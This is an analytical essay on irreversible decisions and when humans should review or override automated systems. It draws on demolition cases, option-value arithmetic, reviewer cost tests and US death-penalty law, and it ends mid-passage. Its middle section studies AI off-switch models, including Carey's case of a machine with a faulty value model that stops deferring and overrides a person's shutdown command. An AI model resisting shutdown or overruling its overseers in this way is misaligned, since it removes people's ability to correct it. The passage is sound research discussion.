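# Irreversible decisions and human discretion in automated systems

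## What makes a decision irreversible, and what discretion adds

Governments, banks, hospitals and software companies use automated decision systems, which are software or fixed rules that decide individual cases or recommend decisions. People can correct many of the errors afterwards, but not when, for example, a prisoner is dead or the only copy of the data is gone. The subject here is errors that can't be corrected, and whether a person should have authority to depart from the system's output before a decision that could cause one takes effect.

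Suppose a British bank holds a customer's payment for an hour because it suspects fraud, and the payment turns out to be genuine. The bank releases the money, and the delay has done little harm. HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* allow a bank much longer to make enquiries. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer, it may delay a domestic payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons, and it must cover any resulting charges and interest, whether or not the payment goes through.

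Everett Tripodis owned a house on Lawton Street in Atlanta. The city sent its warnings that the house was unfit for habitation to the wrong addresses, and the certified letters came back. The notice of the demolition hearing named Lawton Avenue, about 1.4 miles away. The city tore the house down and then sued Tripodis for more than $68,000 in demolition costs, according to WSB Radio's *The city mistakenly tore down this man's home*. The city council refused to compensate him, and according to El Cronista's *The city of Atlanta demolished a man's 100-year-old house by mistake*, no reports since August 2023 describe how the dispute ended. People rather than software ran this procedure, but it worked much like a fixed rule, with a series of steps that led to demolition once someone had marked each one complete.

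### Degrees of reversibility

An irreversible decision is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with losses close to or greater than the original harm. Without the second condition, the word would cover either almost nothing or everything. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working, for example, never gets the afternoon back. Scholars often use the term loosely. A review of environmental research, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research*, reports that 74.7% of the articles that relied substantively on the term gave no explicit definition.

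It is more useful to treat reversibility as a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines it as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system" and judges it by how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the act, and whether something else can replace what was lost. For decisions about individual people, these criteria reduce to four questions.

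1. Can anyone restore the prior state? The bank can. Atlanta can put up another house on the lot, though not the century-old one.
2. At what cost? A day's interest in the one case, the price of a house in the other.
3. Within what time? A restoration can come too late to be worth anything. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, lists among irreversible digital acts a moderator's removal of a post during a political crisis. The moderator can put the post back with a click, but by then the crisis may be over.
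4. Can money stand in for what was lost?

Whether money can make good a loss depends on the person as much as on the object. Tripodis and his mother had bought their house as an investment, so being paid its value would have made good much of their loss, had the city been willing to pay. Eric Arnold, a carpenter in Macon-Bibb County, also in Georgia, was repairing a house for his children and grandchildren when the county demolished it, according to the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents him. Both houses were demolished, but money would replace less of what Arnold lost. Sunstein (2018) adds in a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, that even when something can be done for the victim, outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

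Sunstein's earlier essay separates two reasons for caution that people tend to confuse. The first is lost flexibility. While information is missing, it can be worth paying to keep a choice open, and economists call the value of doing so option value. On this view, a decision-maker should pay a premium for precaution. The second is that some goods differ in kind from money, though they are not infinitely valuable. Sunstein says this view implies no particular policy, only a way of thinking about the loss. Delaying an automated system's decision addresses the first problem if more facts are coming, but it addresses the second only if someone uses the delay to weigh what the system left out.

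Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In Sunstein's main example, climate change, delay may do such harm, so the precaution is to act early. Similarly, an unsafe house left standing for another round of letters may collapse on a neighbour, which nobody can undo.

### Risk, uncertainty and disagreement

Under risk, the decision-maker knows the odds. For example, a bank that has checked thousands of flagged payments may know fairly well what share were fraudulent, and it can set a rule based on that share. Under uncertainty, the odds are unknown, nobody foresaw the case, or people disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

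In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (2013) use two imaginary helpers to distinguish foreseen from unforeseen uncertainty. A clairvoyant can answer any clearly posed question of fact, such as how the next coin will land. They call uncertainty that the clairvoyant could resolve "Small World" uncertainty. If the next flip will give the other gambler a heart attack, the clairvoyant won't mention it, because nobody thought to ask. Only a psychic, who can answer "Will anything strange happen?", could warn of it, and they call this kind of uncertainty "Large World" uncertainty. A plan can respond only to uncertainties that its makers have spelled out, so Chávez and Shachter analyze only the Small World and hope for clues about the rest.

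This gives a fairly precise reason for keeping a person near a decision. She meets the case after the unusual event has happened, so she can perhaps notice it, even though her foresight is no better than that of whoever wrote the rule. However, Chávez and Shachter also warn that people judge plans in hindsight by events that no reasonable planner would have included. One wrongly demolished house is therefore weak evidence that the rule behind it was bad.

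Disagreement is a separate problem, and more data may not resolve it. Li gives the example of an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family is divided between aggressive and palliative care. Everyone has the same scans but disagrees about what they mean for this patient's life. Li calls such conflicting interpretations of the same information "equivocality", a term from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, and concludes that AI can help when information is missing but not when interpretations conflict. Li argues this from social theory, but as a claim about capability it looks too strong, because a model can set out the competing interpretations or suggest a compromise. The question of authority remains, since when the parties disagree about ends, someone must be entitled to decide and answer for the decision.

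### Rules and discretion

A rule fixes in advance which facts count and what follows from them. Discretion is a person's authority to depart from what the rule or the system would decide in a particular case. Overriding the system's output is one way to use that authority. A reviewer who examines a case carefully and agrees with the system has also exercised discretion, though no override appears in the record.

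Atlanta's demolition procedure shows what a rule can miss. City auditors Noble, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *In Rem Process*, found the required documents in all 46 demolition files they examined, including a copy of the certified letter and a photograph of the notice beside the front door. They concluded that the city complied with its requirements. But the audit also found that certified notices come back unclaimed and that some owners may not know their property is up for demolition, WSB-TV (2023) reported. The procedure required reasonable attempts to reach the owner, and mailing a letter counts as an attempt. A returned letter is a sign that the attempt failed, and an official with the authority to act on it could have stopped and looked for a better address. According to El Cronista, Tripodis said the city had a better address for him because he registered the vacant house every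 year. In most cases, though, searching the registry would not have helped. Noble and colleagues found that 92% of the properties the city demolished were not in it.

Li defends discretion on grounds beyond missed facts. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Li notes that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning and a doubtful edge, where the words of the norm do not determine how to apply it. Li also uses the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge of a particular setting, and distinguishes two kinds. Operational *metis* is familiarity with a system, such as an engineer's sense of which database fails under which load, and automation can gradually absorb it. Constitutive *metis*, on Li's account, forms in the encounter itself, as when a doctor works out with a patient what "quality of life" means to him, and writing it down as a rule destroys it. If this division holds,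 the case for discretion will weaken as systems improve only where it rests on operational *metis*. It is hard to tell from outside which kind a given official's judgement relies on, and officials have an interest in claiming that theirs is constitutive.

Reviewers need accurate information as well as authority. A five-person board makes Atlanta's demolition decisions, so human judgement was already part of the process. But a board working from a file with the wrong address will confirm the error, no matter how much discretion it has.

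Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, is another reason people may not use their authority. *Worker Blames Google Maps After Tearing Down Wrong House* (Luckerson, 2016) reports that a demolition crew in Rowlett, Texas, razed a duplex instead of the house it was supposed to demolish a block away, and that an employee blamed Google Maps. This was automation bias only if the crew could see signs that it had the wrong building. A tornado had badly damaged the duplex, so it may well have looked like the right one.

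### Four places for a person

*Automated decision-making* (Ivanov, 2022) distinguishes humans "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Roughly, a human in the loop must agree before the system acts, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and a human out of the loop does neither. Ivanov recommends leaving people out of the loop for quick, standardised, frequent decisions where an error does little harm, and keeping them in or on the loop for complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical stakes. The difference between "in" and "on" matters a lot when an act can't be undone, and finer distinctions are useful for such acts.

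1. A person approves the decision before it takes effect. This review before action still works when the act is irreversible, provided the reviewer has the facts, the time and a real power to refuse.
2. A person can veto the act while it is under way. This works only if the act takes longer than the person needs to notice and respond. A demolition crew gives some warning; a deletion command may give none.
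3. A person takes the cases that the system refers. This works for the cases the system marks as doubtful. A confident error goes straight through.
4. A person hears appeals after the action. By then the loss has occurred, and what remains is compensation and a better rule for the next case.

Arnold's case, as his lawyers describe it, illustrates the second and fourth positions. In September 2023 he persuaded a crew not to demolish his house, but the county left the house on its list and sent another crew seven weeks later. He had stopped the act without changing the decision behind it. His lawsuit now asks for repayment, a ruling that the county violated his rights, and an order against further demolitions without a hearing. None of these would bring back his house, though the order could save other people's.

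An appeal can do more if the authority must wait for its result before acting. It then works like a review before action, except that the affected person has to start it, and someone whose letters went to the wrong address will not. The British payment rules also use waiting, in a system that refers cases. Money that reaches a fraudster may be hard to recover, so the bank holds the payment, a small step it can reverse, to gain time before taking a larger one it may not be able to reverse.

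### What fixed rules offer

A rule is fast and takes little effort to apply once someone has written it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted a local politician whose constituents want the blighted properties around them gone, and they have to live with those properties through every extra month of review. Bypassing the courts can be much faster. Macon-Bibb County demolished more than 800 houses that way in just over three years, by the Institute for Justice's count. Some of those houses were presumably as dangerous as the county believed.

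Rules also make outcomes predictable, but only if people can read the rules. An owner who knows exactly what triggers a demolition order can repair the roof in time, and a lawyer can tell him whether he will win. Arnold, however, could not find out why his house was on the list or how to get it off.

Discretion also makes equal treatment harder. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on like cases, as when two inspectors visit the same house and only one condemns it, or when the same inspector is stricter on Monday than on Friday. A rule applied to the same recorded facts gives the same result each time. Every override brings back some of the variation, and with it a chance of favour or spite. Lawyers for Arnold allege that the head of code enforcement made Arnold's house a "high priority" after he asked officials to spare it. If that is true, discretion hurt him, and he would have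 fared better under a fixed queue.

A consistent rule can still be inaccurate. If it contains a mistake, it repeats that mistake in every case it applies to, and it treats different cases alike whenever nobody recorded the difference between them. Whether people or rules make fewer errors overall is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between bail and medicine.

The cases below are about when a person should be allowed to depart from a system's output on a decision that nobody can undo, and how much speed, accuracy and equal treatment are lost by allowing it.

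### The choice to automate

An individual decision can be irreversible even when the choice to automate such decisions is not, and vice versa. Every demolition in Macon-Bibb was final, but the county could give up its procedure next month. The reverse is easier to overlook. An agency might automate letters that it can withdraw one at a time, and dismiss the staff who used to assess the cases. Appeals could still correct individual letters, but the agency could no longer return to human assessment, because the experienced staff had left and those who stayed were out of practice. Verbruggen connects reversibility with lock-in, where an arrangement becomes harder to leave the longer it has run.

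Low stakes alone don't justify automating a decision with no way to go back. Chávez and Shachter calculate the value of strategies that allow an earlier commitment to be revised, and the same idea applies to an agency that adopts an automated system. The agency can keep the old process available by running it alongside the new one for a year, or by keeping a few assessors working on real cases. Both cost money, which the agency will have wasted if the system works well.

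## Calculating what delay and human review are worth

An agency that keeps its old process running beside the new one pays for the option to switch back. Economists worked out how to value such options in the 1970s, and the same method can be used to calculate when a single irreversible decision is worth delaying. Whether a person should make the final decision requires a separate calculation, because it depends on how good that person's judgement is.

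### Option value

Suppose a city can demolish a house that its records list as dangerous. Demolition gains 100 if the records are right and loses 600 if they are wrong, in whatever units the city uses to compare outcomes. The records are right nine times in ten. Demolishing at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 on average, and leaving the house alone is worth 0, so if the city had to choose today, it should demolish the house.

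Suppose the city can send an inspector and learn the truth before acting, and that the inspection and delay together cost 5. It will go ahead in nine cases out of ten and hold back in the tenth, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85. That is 55 more than the expected value of acting at once, which is 30. The improvement comes entirely from avoiding a loss of 600 one time in ten, which is worth 60 on average, so the city should be willing to pay up to 60 for the inspection and delay.

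The answer changes if mistakes cost little to reverse. A bank, for example, can release a payment it has wrongly blocked. If the odds and the gain stay the same, but a mistake can be undone for 20 with no other harm, acting at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88. Waiting is still worth 85, so acting at once is now better by 3, even though the records are no more accurate. With these figures, waiting is better only if reversing a mistake costs more than 50.

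Sometimes an organisation can make an action reversible before taking it. For example, it can copy a database before deleting it. If the copy costs less than 3 and reduces the cost of a wrong deletion to 20, copying the data and deleting at once is better than waiting for anyone's opinion.

Quasi-option value is the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* credits the idea to work published in 1974 by three economists, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one paper and Claude Henry separately. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a closely related idea, usually called real option value, to business investment. They argued that a company building a plant with only one use should count losing the chance to wait for better information as part of the plant's cost. The two concepts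 differ in their formal details, but both assign a value to the flexibility lost by committing.

Waiting has value only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to reverse, and the decision-maker might learn something in the meantime. The decision-maker doesn't have to be risk-averse. The city in the example treats a loss of 600 as exactly six times as bad as a gain of 100 is good, and it still does better by waiting.

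The OECD gives the example of a forest that a government could preserve or turn into farmland. The government knows what the crops are worth, but not whether the forest holds useful genetic material. If it waits one period, preserving the forest then yields 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while farming yields 140 either way. By waiting, the government can learn which kind of forest it has before it chooses, so it ends up with 320 or 140. If it had committed at the start to permanent preservation, it would end up with 320 or 60. Option value therefore counts against any early commitment, including a commitment never to act.

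The size of option value in practice is much less clear, and the OECD found few estimates. A 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues found that option value justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggests a larger role for option value. Corrigan and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the cost of giving up a year's learning was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement on average, though they had only 158 respondents.

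### When waiting does not pay

Sunstein turns this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. A regulator who does not know how likely an irreversible loss is, or when it might come, should be willing to pay a premium, equal to the option value, to keep her options open. The principle is more modest than a rule against taking any chance of irreversible harm. Under the principle, the city in the demolition example should spend up to 60 on finding out, but go ahead if finding out would cost 70.

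Inaction can also be irreversible, as when an unsafe house collapses before anyone has inspected it. Suppose that each delay carries a one-in-ten chance of such a collapse, with a separate loss of 600. This lowers the expected value of waiting by 60, from 85 to 25, so acting at once, which is worth 30, becomes the better choice. The OECD notes that both global warming and the spending to prevent it may be irreversible. Similarly, when a child-abuse hotline receives a report, both leaving the child at home and taking her away can do permanent harm.

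The principle can still apply when acting and delaying both risk irreversible losses, because an analyst can include both in the calculation. But calling a choice irreversible doesn't establish which option is more cautious. People who favor delay and people who favor action may both be right that the other option is irreversible, so they have to compare how large and how likely the losses are.

The other main objection is that waiting helps only if the city might learn something, but even a small chance of learning is enough. If no inspector comes, the city faces the same choice with the same information and has lost 5, so waiting is worth 25, compared with 30 for demolishing immediately. Let r be the chance that the truth comes out during the delay. If it does, the city gets 90 on average, and if it doesn't, the city demolishes anyway and gets 30. With 5 subtracted for the delay, waiting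 is worth 90r + 30(1 − r) − 5, or 25 + 60r, which exceeds 30 whenever r is above one in twelve. The threshold is this low because a mistake does much more harm than a delay.

This argument applies whether the information comes from an inspector, a sensor in the wall, a second database, or a returned letter. A system could hold every irreversible act for 48 hours and check automatically whether anything had changed. Option value supports that hold just as well as it supports a human reviewer who takes 48 hours, and the hold is probably cheaper. To justify the reviewer, one has to show that she knows or can find out something the system can't.

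### Deferring to a person

One such argument comes from research on whether a machine would let someone switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a particular person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an act whose value to her is U. It can act at once, without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by telling her what it proposes to do and waiting for her to allow it or press the off switch.

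Suppose first that she judges perfectly. She allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields either U or 0, whichever is larger, in every case. Without her, the robot must choose one course for all the cases it cannot tell apart. The best it can do is to act always, which yields the average of U, or never, which yields 0. Writing E for the average over everything U might be, the comparison is

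E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side cannot be smaller, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both 0 and the average of U. The left side is strictly larger whenever the act could turn out either good or bad. With the demolition figures, the left side is 90 and the right side is 30. The difference is 60, which is also what the city should have been willing to pay to learn the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their proof is exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. Here the information is her answer, which reveals whether U is above or below zero.

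So the game gives a reason to ask the person affected. An inspector or a sensor can establish that a roof is unsound, but only Eric Arnold could say what the house he was repairing for his grandchildren was worth to him. In the game, however, the person who decides is also the one whose interests are at stake, which is rarely true of official reviewers. Atlanta's demolition board, for example, decides about other people's houses. The game therefore supports asking the owner more strongly than asking the board, unless the board can find out what the owner knows.

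People also make mistakes. Suppose that the person judges each case correctly with probability q, whether the act is right or wrong. She lets a right act through with probability q, and she lets a wrong one through with probability 1 − q. Deferring to her is then worth

0.9 × q × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 600 = 150q − 60.

Deferring to the reviewer is worth more than 30, the value of acting alone, when q is above 0.6. So a machine that is right 90% of the time should still defer to a reviewer who is right 61% of the time. Most of her mistakes consist of stopping a good act, which loses a gain of 100, whereas stopping a bad one prevents a loss of 600. If q is below 0.4, deferring to her is worth less than never acting.

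The result depends on the reviewer being right in 60% of the cases the machine gets wrong. A reviewer who works from the same file as the machine, or who tends to accept its output, may agree with it in nearly all of those cases while doing well everywhere else. Her accuracy on a random sample would then be high, but deferring to her would gain almost nothing.

The assumption that she errs as often in grave cases as in trivial ones may also be unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the value of the act and β measures how erratic she is. If β is 100, she allows a right demolition about 73% of the time and a wrong one about once in 400, and deferring to her is worth about 66. If β is 1,000, she allows 52% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones, and deferring is worth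 only 26, a little less than acting alone.

They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring, compared with the best the robot could do alone, is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of allowing the act rises with its value to her, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted part is the loss from deferring if she pressed the switch at random. The other part is the value her judgement adds, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the unfavourable case with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because there is little doubt about what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of it.

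A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, and it loses if the person might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a version of the game in which the person first signals her preferences. If she is less than fully rational, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about the person's preferences. Adding more made it defer more and achieve less, so designers can't simply make machines as uncertain as possible.

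### When the machine knows more, or misjudges the person

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption, and one of their examples concerns deleting files. A woman's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. Her software assistant has a piece of code that would delete the files, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

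| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks, and she can answer only yes or no. She should refuse on the old system, where the average is −1, and agree on the new one, where it is +2. The four cases then yield 0, 0, −1 and +5, an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Old code can do little harm and is often useful, and asking about it loses the gain of 3 on the old system. Asking about new code is useful because it can crash the computer, and she knows which system the computer runs, which determines whether it will.

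In this example the best arrangement refers only the dangerous cases to a person. But if the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could choose correctly in all four cases and the average would be 2, higher than under either arrangement. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. This strongly supports giving a reviewer the evidence along with the recommendation. Sharing only some of the information is less reliable. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can sometimes make it optimal for the machine to defer less often.

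Their model, like the original one, assumes that consulting a person takes no time or money. Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the off-switch game depend on this assumption, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. In a real agency, the reviewer is paid a salary and has other cases waiting.

A more serious objection is that the machine may have the wrong model of the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error in how a machine represents a person's values can remove its reason to obey her shutdown command. Suppose, in the demolition example, that someone enters the loss of 600 with the wrong sign, so that the machine counts wrong demolitions as large gains. It then values acting at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 600 = 150 and treats every objection from the person as a mistake. If it assumes that she errs one time in ten, it values deferring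 at 135 and acts without consulting her. The true value of acting alone is still 30, while the true value of deferring to her is 75.

So the machine loses its reason to defer in the kind of case where people would most want to stop it. Carey proposes hard-wiring the shutdown command so that the machine obeys it whatever its own estimates imply. In his example, the machine has a 10% chance of having a faulty value function. If it decides for itself whether to obey, no instructions from the person can produce a positive result. If the command is hard-wired, she can give instructions that yield 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. The hard-wired command still fails if the machine can find a way to act that bypasses the point where the command applies.

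Researchers disagree about whether a machine should ever overrule a person who is making a mistake. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records that Milli and colleagues consider this a feature of such designs, while Carey considers it a bug. The arithmetic supports both positions. If the machine's model is right and q is 0.5, ignoring her gains 15. If the model is wrong, ignoring her can be disastrous, and the machine cannot use that same model to check whether it is right. When the act is irreversible, the mistake cannot be corrected afterwards. This favours letting the reviewer refuse an act regardless of how reliable the system estimates her to be.

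### A test for a reviewer

The same reasoning gives a test for whether a particular reviewer is worth having. It applies where she can stop an act before the system takes it. The test uses the following symbols.

- e is the share of the proposed acts that are wrong.
- h is the share of those wrong acts that she stops.
- L is the loss from a wrong act that goes ahead.
- f is the share of right acts that she stops by mistake.
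- B is the benefit lost each time she stops a right act.
- c is the cost of reviewing one case, including the delay.

Without her, an average case is worth (1 − e)B − eL. With her, the right acts that she lets through are worth (1 − e)(1 − f)B, the wrong acts that she misses cost e(1 − h)L, and the review costs c. Subtracting the first total from the second shows that she improves the outcome when

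e·h·L > (1 − e)·f·B + c.

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the benefit she blocks plus the cost of her review. Irreversibility affects the test through L. In the demolition example, e is 0.1, L is 600, B is 100 and the review cost is 5, so the test becomes 60h > 90f + 5. Four hypothetical reviewers illustrate the test.

| Reviewer | Wrong acts stopped (h) | Right acts stopped (f) | Harm prevented | Good blocked plus cost | Net effect |
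|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 90% | 10% | 54 | 14 | +40 |
| Very cautious | 100% | 50% | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Stops three in ten regardless | 30% | 30% | 18 | 32 | −14 |

The last reviewer overrules the system often, but this doesn't prove her independence, because she stops right and wrong acts at the same rate. If that rate is s, the test becomes 60s > 90s + 5, which no value of s can satisfy. This holds whenever the system's acts are worth taking on average, since stopping them at random loses more value than it saves. If the acts were harmful on average, stopping some at random would help, but shutting the system down would help more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the equivalent for their robot, which never gains by waiting for someone whose stops are unrelated to the value of the act.

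Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer. The third reviewer is right in 90% of cases because she approves everything, yet her review has negative value, while the very cautious reviewer improves the outcome despite being right in only 55% of cases. An organisation that rewarded accuracy would favour the third reviewer over the cautious one. Leaving aside the cost of review, whether a reviewer improves the outcome depends on how much more often she stops wrong acts than right ones. In this example, h must be at least one and a half times f.

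That ratio gets harder to reach as the system improves. If only 1% of its proposals are wrong and nothing else changes, the selective reviewer prevents 5.4 of harm per case but loses 14.9 in blocked right acts and review time. The organisation is then better off without her, although she is as skilled as before. To be worth keeping, she would have to stop wrong acts more than sixteen times as often as right ones, even if her time were free. Only a much larger L can justify keeping her. If a wrong act loses 6,000, she prevents 54 of harm per case and is clearly worth having again. A highly accurate system therefore needs reviewers mainly for its most serious decisions, and reviewing everything it does would waste their time and block many right acts.

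B can be small if a stop only postpones the act. If a reviewer suspends the demolition of a dangerous house for a week, the city can still pull it down afterward. But the delay helps only if someone learns something during the week that distinguishes the right demolitions from the wrong ones. Otherwise, someone has to allow or drop the suspended cases with no more information than before.

The same calculation can show how large L must be for review to be worthwhile. This is useful when the loss is a life or a child's place in her family, because many people will object to putting a number on it. Suppose that 1% of proposals are wrong, that a reviewer stops half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones, and that B is 100 and c is 5. Review is then worthwhile if L is above (0.99 × 0.2 × 100 + 5)/(0.01 × 0.5), which is 4,960. An official who won't put a number on the loss can still ask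 whether it is at least fifty times as bad as wrongly blocking a right act, which may be easy to answer when the loss is a death.

Estimating h and f is harder. Once a reviewer has stopped an act, nobody sees how it would have turned out, so her record includes her misses but omits many of her false alarms. Researchers have found ways to get around this problem for bail judges, and the results are unfavourable to most judges. In many other fields no one has measured either figure, and organisations add a reviewer assuming that h is high and f is low.

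### Overrides as a limited budget

The test treats each case separately, as if a reviewer could overrule the system as often as she liked. In practice, her managers may start to question her overrides, or the places she wants to give people may run out. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker for homeless people who can use a fixed number of overrides over a fixed number of periods. In each period, two households need the same place, and the default rule gives it to the needier one. The caseworker can override the rule and give it to the other household, which raises total welfare if that household would benefit more. The gain from an override, written Δ, is the other household's benefit minus the needier household's, or zero if the needier household would benefit more.

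An override that she spends today is not available tomorrow. Let V(τ, k) be the most welfare she can expect to achieve with τ periods and k overrides left. She should override the rule when

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1).

The right side is the value of having one more override from the next period onwards. The best policy is therefore a threshold that is lower when she has more overrides left. In the last period, she should use an override for any gain at all.

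In the simplest case, a reviewer has two periods and one override. If she saves it, she will use it in the second period on whatever gain is available, so saving it is worth the average gain. She should use it in the first period only if the gain available then is at least that large. Suppose that half of all cases offer no gain and the other half offer a gain of 20. The average is 10, so she should override in the first case that offers any gain. Now suppose that half of the cases offer no gain, 40% offer a gain of 5, and 10% offer a gain of 80. The average is still 10, but she should now pass up a gain of 5 in the first period, because taking it means giving up an expected gain of 10. She therefore overrides in 10% of first-period cases, compared with 50% in the first example.

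Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, multiplying all the gains by the same factor leaves the rate of overrides unchanged, so only the distribution's shape matters. In one simulation with twenty periods and five overrides, the ideal caseworker saved most of her overrides for the final periods when the distribution was fat-tailed (a few gains are enormous), but used them at a nearly constant rate when it was thin-tailed (gains are fairly similar).

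The benefit of overruling an automated system on irreversible decisions is probably fat-tailed. Most overrides improve matters slightly or not at all, but on rare occasions one prevents a catastrophe. If so, a reviewer with a limited number of overrides should ignore the system's small errors and save her overrides for a large one. However, an auditor can't tell a reviewer who is saving her overrides from one who approves everything.

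The model also shows a problem with capping overrides where the stakes are this high, which is that a caseworker who has used her last override must let the next decision through, no matter how bad she knows it is. Managers who want to limit overrides to save time or keep treatment consistent could exempt irreversible acts and cap the rest. The model assumes that the caseworker sees the size of each gain before she decides and knows how gains are distributed, but someone waiting for a disaster that has never happened knows neither very well.

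To see whether real officials behave like this, Pokharel and colleagues used records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelters or transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more help. They relied on their own judgement and had no scoring system to override, so the researchers reconstructed a default by fitting a small decision tree to 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction.

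Overrides varied with the number of places available. In weeks after more people than usual had left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing (19% lower odds for a typical variation in departures). Upgrades from shelter to transitional housing became somewhat more common, though that result was only marginally significant. This fits the model, in which an override gives up less when places are free. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, with odds 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday, and in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in most other months. The model predicts that caseworkers will use overrides early when gains are thin-tailed.

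These findings only weakly support the theory, and Pokharel and colleagues present them as descriptive. They could not observe the gain from any override, so they could not tell whether departing from the default helped the households. The caseworkers also had no explicit budget. Discretion might respond to scarcity for many reasons besides careful rationing, and the Monday peak could come from weekend staffing, if harder cases wait until the full team is back. An override in these records is any decision that disagrees with a tree the researchers built afterwards, so some overrides may be the tree's mistakes. Finally, the model predicts saving where a rare override can prevent a disaster, but the records show only early spending. Pokharel and colleagues suggest looking for saving in intensive-care triage.

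## Death sentences in the United States: mandatory rules against individual judgment

Whereas the St. Louis caseworkers had discretion and no rule, North Carolina's legislature removed discretion in 1974 by requiring a death sentence for everyone convicted of first-degree murder. No software was involved in this or the other capital cases below, but the law worked much like an automated decision system, because the legislature fixed in advance which facts counted and neither judge nor jury could lawfully depart from the result. Over more than twenty years, the Supreme Court examined this rule, the open discretion that came before it and the compromise that outlasted both. Its rulings are the fullest legal test of whether an irreversible decision needs human judgement.

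### Furman and North Carolina's answer

By 1963 every American jurisdiction with a death penalty for murder let the jury choose between death and prison, usually without any standards. *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) ended that. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted Justice Byron White's objection in *Furman* that there was "no meaningful basis for distinguishing" the few murderers who received death from the many who did not. He was objecting to noise, meaning arbitrary variation in who was sentenced to death.

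Ten states responded by making death mandatory for certain crimes, which looked like a way to fix the problem of unguided discretion. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) shows how bluntly this worked. Four men robbed a convenience store. According to the prosecution's evidence, Luby Waxton shot the cashier dead, and Leonard Tucker went in with him and carried out the money. James Woodson, who had been drinking heavily, came along after Waxton hit him and threatened to kill him, and he waited in the car. The prosecutor let Tucker plead guilty to lesser offences, with a sentence of 20 to 30 years, but refused Waxton the same plea. Woodson said that Waxton had coerced him, and he would not consider pleading guilty. The jury convicted Waxton and Woodson, and both had to be sentenced to death. The rule treated the gunman and the lookout alike, while the prosecutor's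 decision to accept a plea spared Tucker.

Five justices set the sentences aside, two of them because they opposed the death penalty in all circumstances. The other three, Potter Stewart, Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens, found that American juries and legislatures had long ago rejected automatic death sentences, and that the North Carolina law had hidden the jury's discretion without removing it. Jurors who thought death too harsh had often refused to convict people who were plainly guilty. In the District of Columbia, where death was mandatory until 1962, juries convicted in only 12 of 60 first-degree murder trials between July 1953 and February 1960. Under such a law the jury still decides through its verdict who dies, with no standards to guide it and no later review of the sentence.

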